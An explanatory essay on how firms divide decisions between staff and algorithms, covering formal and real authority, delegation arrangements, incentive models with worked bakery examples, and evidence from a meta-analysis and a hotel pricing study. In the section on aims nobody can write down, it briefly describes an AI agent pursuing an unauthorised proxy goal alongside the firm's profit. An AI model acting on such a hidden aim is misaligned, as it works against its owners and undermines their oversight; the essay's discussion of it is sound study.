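# Who should have the final say when firms use algorithms: the case for and against keeping a human in the loop

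## What it means to share a decision between staff and an algorithm

Firms use algorithms for many decisions that their staff once made on their own, such as how much stock to order, which applicants to interview and which loans to grant. An algorithm here means any computer system that recommends or makes a decision, from a scoring rule with a few inputs to a large language model. A firm that uses one must then choose whether a member of staff decides, the system decides, or each decides in different cases. Researchers in economics, management, psychology and computer science have studied that choice and disagree about it.

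Suppose a woman manages a small supermarket. At six each morning the chain's ordering system recommends how many loaves of bread to order, based on past sales, the weekday and the weather forecast. Today it recommends 140. She knows that the school across the road is holding a sports day. This is *private information*, meaning something a person knows about a case that the algorithm's data do not contain. She raises the order to 180. This is an *override*, a departure from what the algorithm recommended. She can do this because the chain has given her the *decision right* over bread, meaning the recognised power in an organisation to make a given decision. No order reaches the bakery until she confirms it, so the chain has a *human in the loop*, a design in which a person must make, approve or be able to change each decision before it takes effect.

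The chain might later buy a system that checks the stockroom, compares suppliers and places the order itself. That would be an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions instead of only advising.

### Formal and real authority

The manager formally decides the bread order every morning, but she controls it only if she has looked at the shelves and thought about the sports day before confirming it at six o'clock. If she has forty product lines to confirm before the doors open and approves each one without checking, the system controls the order.

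*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's proposal, but a boss who has not studied the matter knows of no better option, and choosing blindly could turn out much worse. In the paper's formal model, if the two have roughly compatible aims, it is rational for the uninformed boss to rubber-stamp the proposal, so rubber-stamping need not be a sign of laziness. Overload makes it more likely, because a boss with many activities has little time to learn about each, and so does urgency. The paper also mentions the outside members of a thesis jury, who can do little but accept the thesis if they waited for the finished document before getting involved.

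The argument carries over to software fairly well. An ordering system has no career interests, but somebody chose its objective, and a system tuned to cut waste will recommend fewer loaves than a manager who has to face customers when the shelf is empty would order. A manager who receives forty recommendations at six in the morning also faces both overload and urgency.

Control over the options matters too. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI and concludes that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. If the screen offers the manager 130, 140 or 150 loaves, she may never consider 180. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, offers a usable test: approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections,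 ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate.

Formal and real authority are easy to swap by accident. Espinal Maya (2026), in *From Automation to Augmentation*, links an AI system's superior information to formal authority and a worker's contextual judgement to real authority. On Aghion and Tirole's definitions, however, superior information is a source of real authority whoever has it, and formal authority comes from the firm's rules. Espinal Maya's review also found little evidence on who holds decision authority. Of 120 papers on human-centred work with technology, only 14 addressed the question directly.

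Part of the difficulty is measuring who decides. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and correcting for proposals that subordinates withhold because they expect to be overruled. Software needs no such correction, but the count can still mislead, because a manager who never changes an order may agree with every one or may not be reviewing them.

### Six ways to arrange the decision

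The arrangements below run from full human control to none.

| Arrangement | In the shop | Formal authority | Real authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides alone | The manager works out the bread order herself | Manager | Manager |
| The person decides with advice | She sees the figure of 140 and types in a quantity | Manager | Manager if she weighs the figure against what she knows; the algorithm if she copies it |
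| The algorithm proposes and the person must approve | The order form arrives filled in and waits for her confirmation | Manager | The algorithm, for every order she confirms unchecked |
| The algorithm acts and the person may intervene | The order goes out at seven unless she stops it | The algorithm may order; the manager may cancel | The algorithm, except where she notices a problem in time |
| Person and algorithm split the cases | The system orders tinned goods and she orders bread | Each over its own cases | Each over its own cases, along with whoever wrote the sorting rule |
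| The algorithm decides alone | The system orders everything and she unpacks it | The algorithm, under a grant that head office can withdraw | The algorithm, along with whoever set its objective |

A manager has exactly the same rights whether she receives advice from an algorithm or approves its decisions, but the effort differs. When she receives advice, she still has to enter a number in a blank box, whereas an approval form is already filled in, so agreeing is the easiest thing to do. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop, but the power to intervene does so only if she can stop the order before it takes effect.

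Aghion and Tirole use the term *contingent delegation* for letting someone act first and overruling them later at a cost. Because of that cost, a sensible supervisor intervenes only against large errors. If cancelling a delivery costs £60, she lets through an order that is ten loaves too large even when she has spotted the mistake. *Selective delegation* splits the cases by a rule set in advance, which avoids the late correction, but its results depend on the rule.

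AI agents require finer distinctions, because one task may contain dozens of small decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver is consulted only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, and so approves far fewer actions than a manager who must confirm every order. An observer can read the log and press an off switch. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for undersea teleoperation. Feng and colleagues' main claim is that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a firm can make even a very capable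 agent ask before each step.

Users also drift from one arrangement into another without management deciding that they should. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on usage records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though not every interruption is supervision. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive.

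### How the work and the learning divide

Research on organisation design, the study of how to divide work and combine the results, uses two dimensions to describe how a person and an algorithm share a decision. The first is whether they work in sequence, so that only the last output directly determines the result, or in parallel, so that both outputs feed into it. The second is whether they do different tasks or the same one.

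| | Different tasks | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| **In sequence** | The algorithm forecasts demand; the manager turns the forecast into an order | The algorithm recommends a quantity; the manager decides the quantity afresh |
| **In parallel** | The algorithm forecasts walk-in sales, the manager forecasts catering orders, and the order is the sum | Each forecasts total demand separately, and the order is the average |

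When staff and an algorithm act in sequence, whoever acts last has the final say. In popular discussion, sharing a decision mostly means specialisation, with each side doing what it does best. Having both do the same task duplicates work, but it can improve the decision because their errors can cancel out. Suppose a shop will sell 150 loaves. If the algorithm forecasts 140 and the manager forecasts 170, their average is 155, which is closer than either forecast. This benefit disappears when both err in the same direction.

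How staff and the algorithm learn also varies in two ways. First, each side may get feedback on its own contribution or only on the joint result. If head office reports only the day's waste, the manager cannot tell whether her correction or the original figure was at fault, and she may confidently draw a lesson from chance. She can tell which was wrong if the system logs both numbers and compares each with actual sales. Second, each side may or may not be able to learn from the other's experience. The manager may see the data behind the recommendation, and the system may receive her reasons for changing it. Even without this exchange, the two influence each other, because whichever comes later in a sequence learns only from the cases that reach it.

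How well a human and an algorithm adapt together may depend on who goes first. In *When Should AI Follow?*, Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) built a computational model in which a simulated human gives more weight to recent outcomes and a simulated AI gives equal weight to all outcomes within a window of past ones. Joint performance was highest when the AI followed a high-performing human. When a low-performing human went first, broad random search helped more. How far these results apply to a real shop depends on whether its managers and ordering systems weight past outcomes as the model assumes.

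### Augmentation and substitution

*Augmentation* means using an algorithm to help a person do a task, and *substitution* means using it to do the task in the person's place. Both terms describe tasks, and a job or decision usually contains several. *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go* (Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade, 2024) lists inventory among the decisions that AI already makes and hiring among those that people still typically make. Yet by then JP Morgan Chase had automated the assessment of job candidates, while its human resources managers still chose among them.

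Raisch and Krakowski (2021) wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Management* in reply to three business books that advised firms to augment staff instead of automating, which here means substituting algorithms for staff. They objected that a firm cannot settle on just one, because each tends to lead to the other.

Augmentation leads to substitution because the firm learns the rules of the task by working with the system. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced managers spent a year with an AI system looking for reliable predictors of job performance and removing biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment. At Symrise, a fragrance company, master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining the patterns that a system found in a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The company then let the system generate new formulas by itself.

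Automating one task can lead to augmentation in the tasks before and after it, and later in the task itself. Once Symrise had automated the generation of formulas, its perfumers had to enter each customer's objectives in a form the system could use. They then worked with the system to refine the formula they chose, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Managers may also have to return to an automated task when conditions change. If bankers come to need data-science skills that past employees lacked, a hiring model built on data about those employees will pick the wrong people, and managers will have to take part in selection again.

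The evidence for these steps is uneven. Both companies moved from augmentation to substitution, and at Symrise the change spread to neighbouring tasks, but the return of JP Morgan Chase's managers was a prediction. Raisch and Krakowski also held that managers would stay involved because machines cannot carry what they learn from one task to another, which is no longer true of general-purpose language models. The point about changing conditions still holds, because a rival bakery opening next door would make the shop's sales history misleading however good the software was.

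### Complementarity and the ways it fails

Firms that keep both a person and an algorithm usually hope for *complementarity*, which means that the two together do better than either does alone. If the algorithm's forecast of bread sales is off by 12 loaves on an average day and the manager's by 20, their joint forecast must be off by fewer than 12. Complementarity also requires the two to disagree sometimes. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, which surveys 39 papers in the journal *Management Science*, notes of a loan experiment that without disagreement, the joint outcome would simply be the algorithm's.

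People can disagree with an algorithm too much or too little. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, such as when the manager ignores the figure after one bad Saturday. *Automation bias* is giving an algorithm's output more weight than it deserves, such as when she confirms 1,400 loaves because that is the number on the screen.

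*Coadaptation* occurs when people change how they work in response to an algorithm and their actions also change the algorithm. If the manager starts adding ten loaves every day and the system learns from her orders, its recommendations will rise and she will have to decide whether to keep adding ten. Researchers have seldom studied both directions at once. Of the 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews, 23 used single-shot designs with no adaptation, and only 7 involved mutual adaptation.

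There are four views on who should decide. The first is that a person should keep the final say, the second is that the algorithm should decide where it performs better, and the third is that firms should divide decisions between people and algorithms case by case. The fourth is that human review is often nominal, so the formal arrangement does not reliably show who is in control. People who hold these views disagree about whether people add information when they override an algorithm, whether they stay attentive and skilled when they work with a good one, how people and algorithms change each other over time, and whether explanations help people judge when to overrule an algorithm. They also disagree about whether those affected by a decision trust it more, and think it fairer, when a person makes it.

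## The case for giving a person the final say

The most familiar reason for giving a person the final say is that the person may know something the algorithm does not, as the supermarket manager did when she raised her bread order before the sports day. Economists have added two more reasons. A firm cannot write everything it wants into an algorithm's objective, so somebody has to judge what the outcomes are worth. And a person who expects to make a decision has more reason to look into it than one who expects the system to make it.

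### Knowledge that the data lack

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that much of the knowledge behind economic decisions is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, so the people who have it should decide. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn this argument into a formal model and illustrate it with a café chain. A local manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort. She puts in more if she owns the shop and the ovens, because she could still earn money from what she learns after a falling-out with head office. If head office owns them, the knowledge is useless to her on her own. As long as nobody can transfer what she knows, she and head office together earn more when she has control.

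Brynjolfsson and Hitzig spend most of their chapter, however, arguing that AI makes such knowledge transferable. Once data systems carry it to head office, the gains from coordinating many shops can outweigh the loss of local motivation. In the 1980s, for example, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used live forecasts of customer traffic to direct when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the person on the spot still has an advantage in rare situations with little data and in reading signals such as tone of voice, but they expect that advantage to shrink as AI improves.

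In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that knowledge can also move from the centre to local decision-makers. Franchise chains keep a lot of know-how about marketing and supply at head office, while a manual already covers many local decisions. With good enough AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand as well as a chain does. This dispute is about which people should decide, though, and neither side shows that a person does better than an algorithm with the same facts. The argument from private information is most convincing for facts like the sports day, which turn up too late or too rarely for anyone to build a data feed.

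The manager also has to use her knowledge well. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who has private information and an AI recommendation but may combine them badly, so AI help can make decisions worse. One error it studies is correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping evidence as independent. A manager who cuts the bread order because of rain makes this error if the forecast of 140 loaves already allowed for rain. Field data are needed to show how often real overrides add information.

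### Aims that nobody can write down in full

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to fill in something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement means working out what each action would be worth in each situation.

Suppose a bank's system estimates a 5% chance that a payment is fraudulent. Approving a fraudulent payment would cost the bank £200, so approval has an expected cost of £10. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer. If that costs the bank £10, refusal has an expected cost of £9.50 and the bank should refuse. If it costs £20, refusal has an expected cost of £19 and the bank should approve. The right decision therefore depends on the cost of annoying a customer as well as on the prediction, and somebody has to estimate that cost.

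In the paper's model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff they can learn only by thinking about it. Without judgement, even perfect prediction has no value, because the decision-maker knows which situation has arisen but not what to do about it, and so takes the safe action, as they would have without the prediction. Prediction helps someone who can judge, partly because they don't have to think about situations that never arise.

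None of this requires a person to judge every case. The bank can decide once how bad it is to annoy a customer and program that in. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb speculate that machines will handle the most common situations, where people already know the best action, and the rarest, where nobody knows of anything better than a default, which a machine can apply. People would judge the cases in between. This conflicts with the popular idea that the hardest cases should always go to a person. Firms can also reduce the number of cases people need to judge by studying how they decide them and programming in the answers.

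The same economists have since put more weight on flexibility. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) point out that full automation requires a firm to fix its judgement in advance, whereas a person can adjust as the work goes on. In their model, work on a task continues only while the person or system doing it keeps spotting the next improvement, so small differences in the ability to spot improvements compound. A designer who spots the next improvement 90% of the time makes nine on average before the work stops, while an automated system that spots it 81% of the time makes about four. They conclude that better tools can make full automation less attractive by making flexible human judgement more productive.

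That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that machines can't judge better than people. The 2025 model assumes that automated judgement can at best equal a person's, and the 2019 paper assumed that only people can judge at all. Language models make both assumptions look doubtful. If a shop uses one to decide whether to refund an angry customer, it will take into account consequences that nobody spelled out. It is harder to tell whether it weighs them as the firm would.

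Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the rewards that developers specify for AI systems to a contract, which can never cover every contingency, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an AI agent that values both the firm's profit and a proxy score from a task that nobody authorised, and the owner cannot remove the second aim by contract. Even an agent with no rival aim can cause losses if the firm stated its own aims incompletely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the remaining remedies are human review and built-in limits on what the agent can do. Letting an agent take more kinds of action reduces the need for review, but more can go wrong. This is a good argument for having a person review consequential actions, but a much weaker one for having a person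 approve every bread order.

### Authority as a reason to find out

A firm may have a reason to let its staff decide even when its algorithm chooses better than they do. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority to show why. In this version, an AI does the boss's research.

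Suppose the supermarket can run one of several promotions at its bakery counter next month. One is best for the chain and would earn it B. Another is the manager's favourite, perhaps because it is less work for her, and would earn the chain αB, where α is above 0 and at most 1. The manager gets a benefit b from her favourite and βb from the one that is best for the chain, where β has the same range as α. At least one other promotion would lose so much money that running none is better than choosing one without knowing which is which.

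At first nobody knows which promotion is which. The AI finds out with probability E, at no extra cost, and everyone knows E. The manager finds out with probability e, which is also her level of effort, and each extra bit of effort is harder for her than the last.

If the manager has authority, she runs her favourite whenever she has found out which it is. Otherwise she accepts the AI's recommendation, if it has one. The chain's expected payoff is

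eαB + (1 − e)EB

If the AI has authority, it runs the chain's best promotion whenever it has identified it, and the manager's suggestion counts only when it has not. The chain's expected payoff is then

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The manager's effort depends on who decides. When she decides, finding out for herself gets her b instead of the Eβb she could expect from the AI's recommendation, a gain of (1 − Eβ)b. When the AI decides, her findings matter only if the AI has failed, so her expected gain is (1 − E)b. Since β is at most 1, she gains at least as much from effort when she decides. Athey and her co-authors warn that giving the AI authority can tempt people to "fall asleep at the wheel".

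Suppose effort e reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2, and b = 1. Her optimal effort is then 1 − Eβ when she decides and 1 − E when the AI does. The table uses α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and B = 100.

| Chance that the AI finds out (E) | Effort if the manager decides | Effort if the AI decides | Chain's payoff if the manager decides | Chain's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
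| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 93.8 | 95.2 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 98.0 | 100.0 |

A better but imperfect AI can lower profit. Going from no AI to one that works half the time lowers the chain's payoff by at least 16, because the manager's effort drops by more than the AI makes up for. The payoff does not return to 90 until E reaches about 0.9. Giving the manager authority reduces the loss by at most 1.6 in this example, so who decides matters far less than whether the chain brings in a mediocre AI.

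The case for human authority also weakens as the AI improves. Above E = 0.8, the chain does better if the AI decides. By E = 1, the manager's remaining effort only hurts the chain, because its only effect is to replace the chain's best promotion with her own favourite.

The fall in profit is the less robust result. With these costs, a manager without an AI finds out everything, which is generous to her. If effort cost her twice as much, she would find out half the time, and the chain would earn only 45 without an AI. It would earn 62 with her in charge and an AI that works half the time, and every further improvement in the AI would raise profit. The switch to AI authority would still come at E = 0.8. The model also treats the manager's effort as free to the chain, because it assumes that she never quits or asks for higher pay.

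Human authority pays only if the manager's interests are close enough to the chain's. With quadratic effort costs, α must exceed 1/(2 − β), which is about 0.83 when β is 0.8. If her favourite earned the chain 80 instead of 90, the AI should decide however weak it was. (Readers who check this against the working paper should start from the payoffs. Its closed-form condition inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, and would wrongly imply that AI authority is always best with quadratic costs.)

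### Four kinds of AI

Athey and her co-authors sort AI systems by who has authority and by whether the firm gains from improving the system.

| | AI has authority | Person has authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm wants a better AI** | Replacement AI | Augmentation AI |
| **Firm wants a worse AI** | Unreliable AI | Antagonistic AI |

*Replacement AI* performs so well that the firm lets it decide and aims eventually to do without the person. *Augmentation AI* is weaker and advises staff whose goals are close to the firm's. These staff work almost as hard when the AI improves, so the firm gains from improving it.

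*Unreliable AI* also has authority, but the firm still needs people to find an answer when it fails. If they cut their effort sharply as the system improves, the firm may deliberately run a worse version than it could. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a sweet spot where the system errs often enough to keep staff alert. Such a point doesn't always exist, however. With quadratic effort costs, the chain's payoff curves upwards as E rises, so its best choice is always either no AI or the best one available.

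In *antagonistic AI*, the strangest of the four, the person decides, but the firm biases the AI towards options she dislikes so that she works harder to avoid depending on it. In the version of the example where effort costs twice as much, E is 0.5 and the manager is in charge, the chain could rig the AI to recommend a promotion worth 90 to the chain instead of 100, and 0.2 to the manager instead of 0.8. Her effort would rise from 0.30 to 0.45, and the chain's payoff from 62 to just over 65. This calculation leaves out what she might do if she discovered that her employer had rigged the system.

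Extra effort can also serve the wrong end. Miller reports Athey's own example of a hiring manager who prefers applicants like themselves. An unbiased AI would antagonise this manager into reading every application to make a case for the candidate who looks like them. The firm would get more effort from the manager, but the bias would remain. If the firm let the AI overrule the manager instead, the manager would be unmotivated.

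### What changes when the assumptions do

The model assumes that once the AI knows the payoffs, it picks what is best for the firm. There is good reason to doubt this, because a firm's aims are hard to write down. Suppose the chain specified its objective slightly wrongly, so that the AI's pick is worth 85 to it instead of 100, while the manager's benefits stay the same. At E = 0.95 the chain now earns about 83 if she decides and 81 if the AI does. Even at E = 1 the chain earns more if she decides, because her favourite is worth 90 to it. So the case for human authority weakens only if the AI is both well informed and has the right objective.

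In the model, the manager responds only by changing how much effort to make. There is some evidence for this response. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions. But people also care how they look, and *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies workers who worry about being seen to rely on AI. In its model, a worker who disagrees with the AI should switch to its answer whenever the AI is more likely to be right than she is. If evaluators penalise visible reliance, she switches only when the AI's advantage exceeds the penalty. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time and the penalty is worth ten percentage points, a worker who is 75% sure of her own answer will keep it. Giving her the final say then makes the decision worse, because the AI's answer was five points more likely to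 be right.

Giving someone the final say may also fail to make them put in effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who keeps the final decision and can either accept the AI's answer or work the problem out. She may rationally accept the AI's answer even when her own would be more accurate. If she would be right 85% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, and a correct decision is worth £10 to her, working the problem out gains her 50p on average. If avoiding the effort is worth more than 50p to her, she will accept the AI's answer.

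A firm could pay for effort instead, but paying only for accurate results motivates checking less as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a worker whose effort matters only when the AI has made an error that she might catch, so her reward for checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. When that rate falls from 10% to 1%, the firm must offer a bonus ten times as large to keep her checking as hard, and the required bonus grows without limit as errors approach zero. In the model by Athey and her co-authors, having the final say still gives the manager some motivation even when the AI is perfect, provided that she and the firm want different things, although the firm has the least use for her effort then.

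The assumption that everyone knows E affects who should have the final say. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that firms want more effort on each project than workers choose to give, even when workers judge the AI correctly, and that misjudging its capability distorts their effort further. In the bakery example, if the AI works half the time but the manager believes it works 90% of the time, the chain's payoff drops from 74 to 61.2 when she decides and from 72.5 to 54.5 when the AI does. Overrating the AI therefore strengthens the case for human authority. Underrating it can favor AI authority instead. If she believes the AI works only 10% of the time, the chain earns 86.8 with her in charge and 90.5 with the AI in charge, because putting the AI in charge combines its choices with her near-maximum effort.

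The model also assumes that whichever party does not decide can prove its findings to the other. A manager can prove that the school has a sports day by showing the calendar, but she cannot easily prove that customers seem tired of rye bread. If she can prove none of what she learns, and the AI cannot use unproven findings, her effort is worthless under AI authority and the chain earns only EB. At E = 0.5 that is 50, compared with 74 if she decides, and AI authority becomes better at E = 0.9 instead of 0.8. The arguments from private information and motivation reinforce each other here, because the harder her knowledge is to pass on, the better the AI must be before it should decide.

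Finally, the model covers only one decision, and nobody learns from it. A real chain handles thousands of bread orders and can change who decides as evidence comes in. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a policy in which a firm keeps adjusting the AI's authority as the firm learns how well the AI performs. That weakens the case for a permanent human veto, though it leaves open who should have authority at the start. People also learn. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) studies an algorithm that chooses which information to show a person who makes repeated decisions and learns from experience. The most informative data are not always the best to show, because the person may misread them. When staff can learn, an AI's value to them depends on more than its accuracy.

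### Who draws up the options

Whoever draws up a manager's options has real authority over her decision, and that may be someone outside her firm. *Behavioural feasible set* examines firms that buy language models from vendors. A firm can change its prompts and workflows, and its staff can rephrase their questions, but only the vendor can change the training that shapes what a model will recommend.

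The paper tested how much models' recommendations change with circumstances. It put 20 business dilemmas to four models, 50 times each in neutral form and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders, competitors and a financial crisis. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious option in every neutral run of every dilemma. Under pressure, GPT's majority answer changed in 15 of the 60 combinations of dilemma and pressure, and Claude's changed in 1.

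A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1, an open model, suggests that the vendor's training is a cause. Before that training, the model's majority answer changed in 20 of the 30 cases in which it had started out cautious. After it, the answer changed in 5 of 57 such cases. Training also changed how the model ranked five groups affected by a business decision. It put shareholders first 69% of the time before training and 28% after, while the share for customers rose from 8% to 42%.

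These were small models with minimal prompts, and firms should sometimes want rigidity. Few food companies would benefit from a model that gave contamination less weight when money was short. But the rankings show that language models already contain judgements about whose interests matter, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reserved those judgements for people. A manager who picks from a model's shortlist starts from priorities that neither she nor her employer chose.

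Letting the AI control the options also undermines the argument from motivation. In the model by Athey and her co-authors, a manager who investigates learns about every promotion, including her favourite. If the screen instead shows only the AI's pick, and she can only approve it or run nothing, she gains nothing by investigating, so she makes no effort and approves whatever appears. At E = 0.5 the chain then earns 50. It would earn 74 if she could choose freely, and 72.5 if the AI decided but took her suggestion whenever it had no answer of its own. On these numbers, the chain earns more with a manager who has no formal authority but can propose her own options than with one who can only approve or reject.

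## The case for letting the algorithm decide

Supporters of letting the algorithm decide can accept that a manager sometimes knows something the ordering system's data lack. They object to giving her a veto because she also changes some orders that were already right, the chain has to pay for the time she spends checking, and orders wait while she is busy. She may also have interests that differ from the chain's. If the algorithm is more accurate on average, her useful corrections have to outweigh these drawbacks to justify the veto.

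Arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 yes-or-no lending decisions and gets 900 right, and an employee reverses 100 of them. If the employee picks those 100 at random from all 1,000, about ten reversals will correct a mistake and ninety will create one, leaving 820 right decisions. To leave accuracy unchanged, half of the reversed decisions must have been wrong, so the employee has to find cases in which the system is wrong five times as often as usual. If the system is right 99% of the time, the employee has to find cases in which it is wrong fifty times as often as usual. Private information like the sports day can pick out such cases, but a general feeling that the system looks wrong today probably can't.

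### Averages from 106 experiments

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. If people's scores on a forecasting test typically differ from the average by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the alternative it was compared with. The table also gives 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values for the true average.

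| Person and AI together, compared with | Tasks | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two alone | Making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two alone | Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two alone | Those where people beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
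| The better of the two alone | Those where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI help than without it, but on average the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger, would have done better still. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by more than half a standard deviation. A person made the final choice in more than 95% of the systems, so the results come close to a direct test of the human veto. Giving people the AI's explanations or confidence levels made no significant difference to performance.

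One of the experiments used the same screen, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. According to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, AI alone also did best at demand forecasting, which weakens the case for giving the supermarket manager the final say.

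The average for creating content, such as text or images, is based on only 34 results and could plausibly be zero, but it is significantly better than the average for decisions. The researchers guess that a person supplies the idea and the AI fills in the routine parts, so each does what it is better at.

The average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any single workplace, because the results varied enormously and almost none of the variation was due to chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because the better of two noisy averages tends to look better than it really is, and because a firm has to choose before it knows whether the human or the algorithm will do better. Many participants were students or people doing small online jobs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes two field experiments, one on loans and one on stocking car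 parts, which found that human changes added value. The comparison with people alone, however, may overstate the benefit of AI help, since Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies in which it works.

The sample also ends seven months after ChatGPT's release, and about 85% of the results concern choices from a fixed list of options. It therefore cannot show how well people work with current language models, which can answer questions about a recommendation and revise it, or with agents that carry out whole tasks. If the old pattern still holds, adding a person will make results worse on more tasks as AI improves. But Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that generative AI suits collaboration better than earlier systems did, because people can redraft work with it. Early studies of generative AI could seldom test this because they usually did not measure how the AI performed alone.

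Most of these experiments also measured overall accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. When people read X-rays or set bail, a few mistakes do far more damage than the rest. Vaccaro and her co-authors accept that a firm may want to keep a person involved in such decisions even if the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, provided the person prevents some of the worst mistakes.

### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

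A person with the final say can also do harm by being slow to act. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine small hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside company. The company's software revises its recommendation for a given room and date about once a week. The managers change the price only about once every five weeks, and when they do, they copy the recommendation exactly about 84% of the time.

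The researchers explain this with a model in which changing a price takes effort. The best price for a room keeps changing. The algorithm's data, which include bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices, capture some of these changes. The manager can discover the rest by thinking; she may remember, for example, that the chef is on leave. Each time she looks at a price, she has three options. She can leave it alone, which takes no effort. She can give it some attention and accept the algorithm's recommendation, which takes a little effort and one click. Or she can work out her own price, which takes more thought and means typing it in on another screen.

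The company that designs the software wants its clients to earn more because it advertises their results to win new clients. It doesn't share the manager's effort, so it wants more price changes than she finds worthwhile. A large recommended change is more likely to get her attention, which gives the company a reason to exaggerate. Garcia and his co-authors could not see inside the software, but they estimate from the managers' behaviour that it inflates each recommended change by about 20%.

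Suppose a room is priced at £100 and the algorithm's data point to £110, but the software exaggerates and recommends £112. If the manager would have ignored £110 but accepts £112, the price ends up £2 too high instead of £10 too low. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the pricing error, so it falls by 96%. If she would have accepted £110 anyway, the exaggeration only does damage. Managers seem to allow for exaggeration. When they set a price by hand, they change it by an average of only 0.72% for each 1% change recommended, although this is partly because they mostly set prices by hand when they disagree with the recommendation.

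The researchers then simulated letting the algorithm set prices. With managers in charge, the hotels recover only 1% to 3% of the profit they would lose by never changing a price. With the algorithm in charge, they recover 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. In the model, those larger figures equal the share of the best price's movement that the algorithm's data capture. The managers could in principle have discovered the remaining 64% to 96%. The algorithm did better with much less information because it used what it had every day. About 80% of the gain came from changing prices more often and about 10% from ending the exaggeration.

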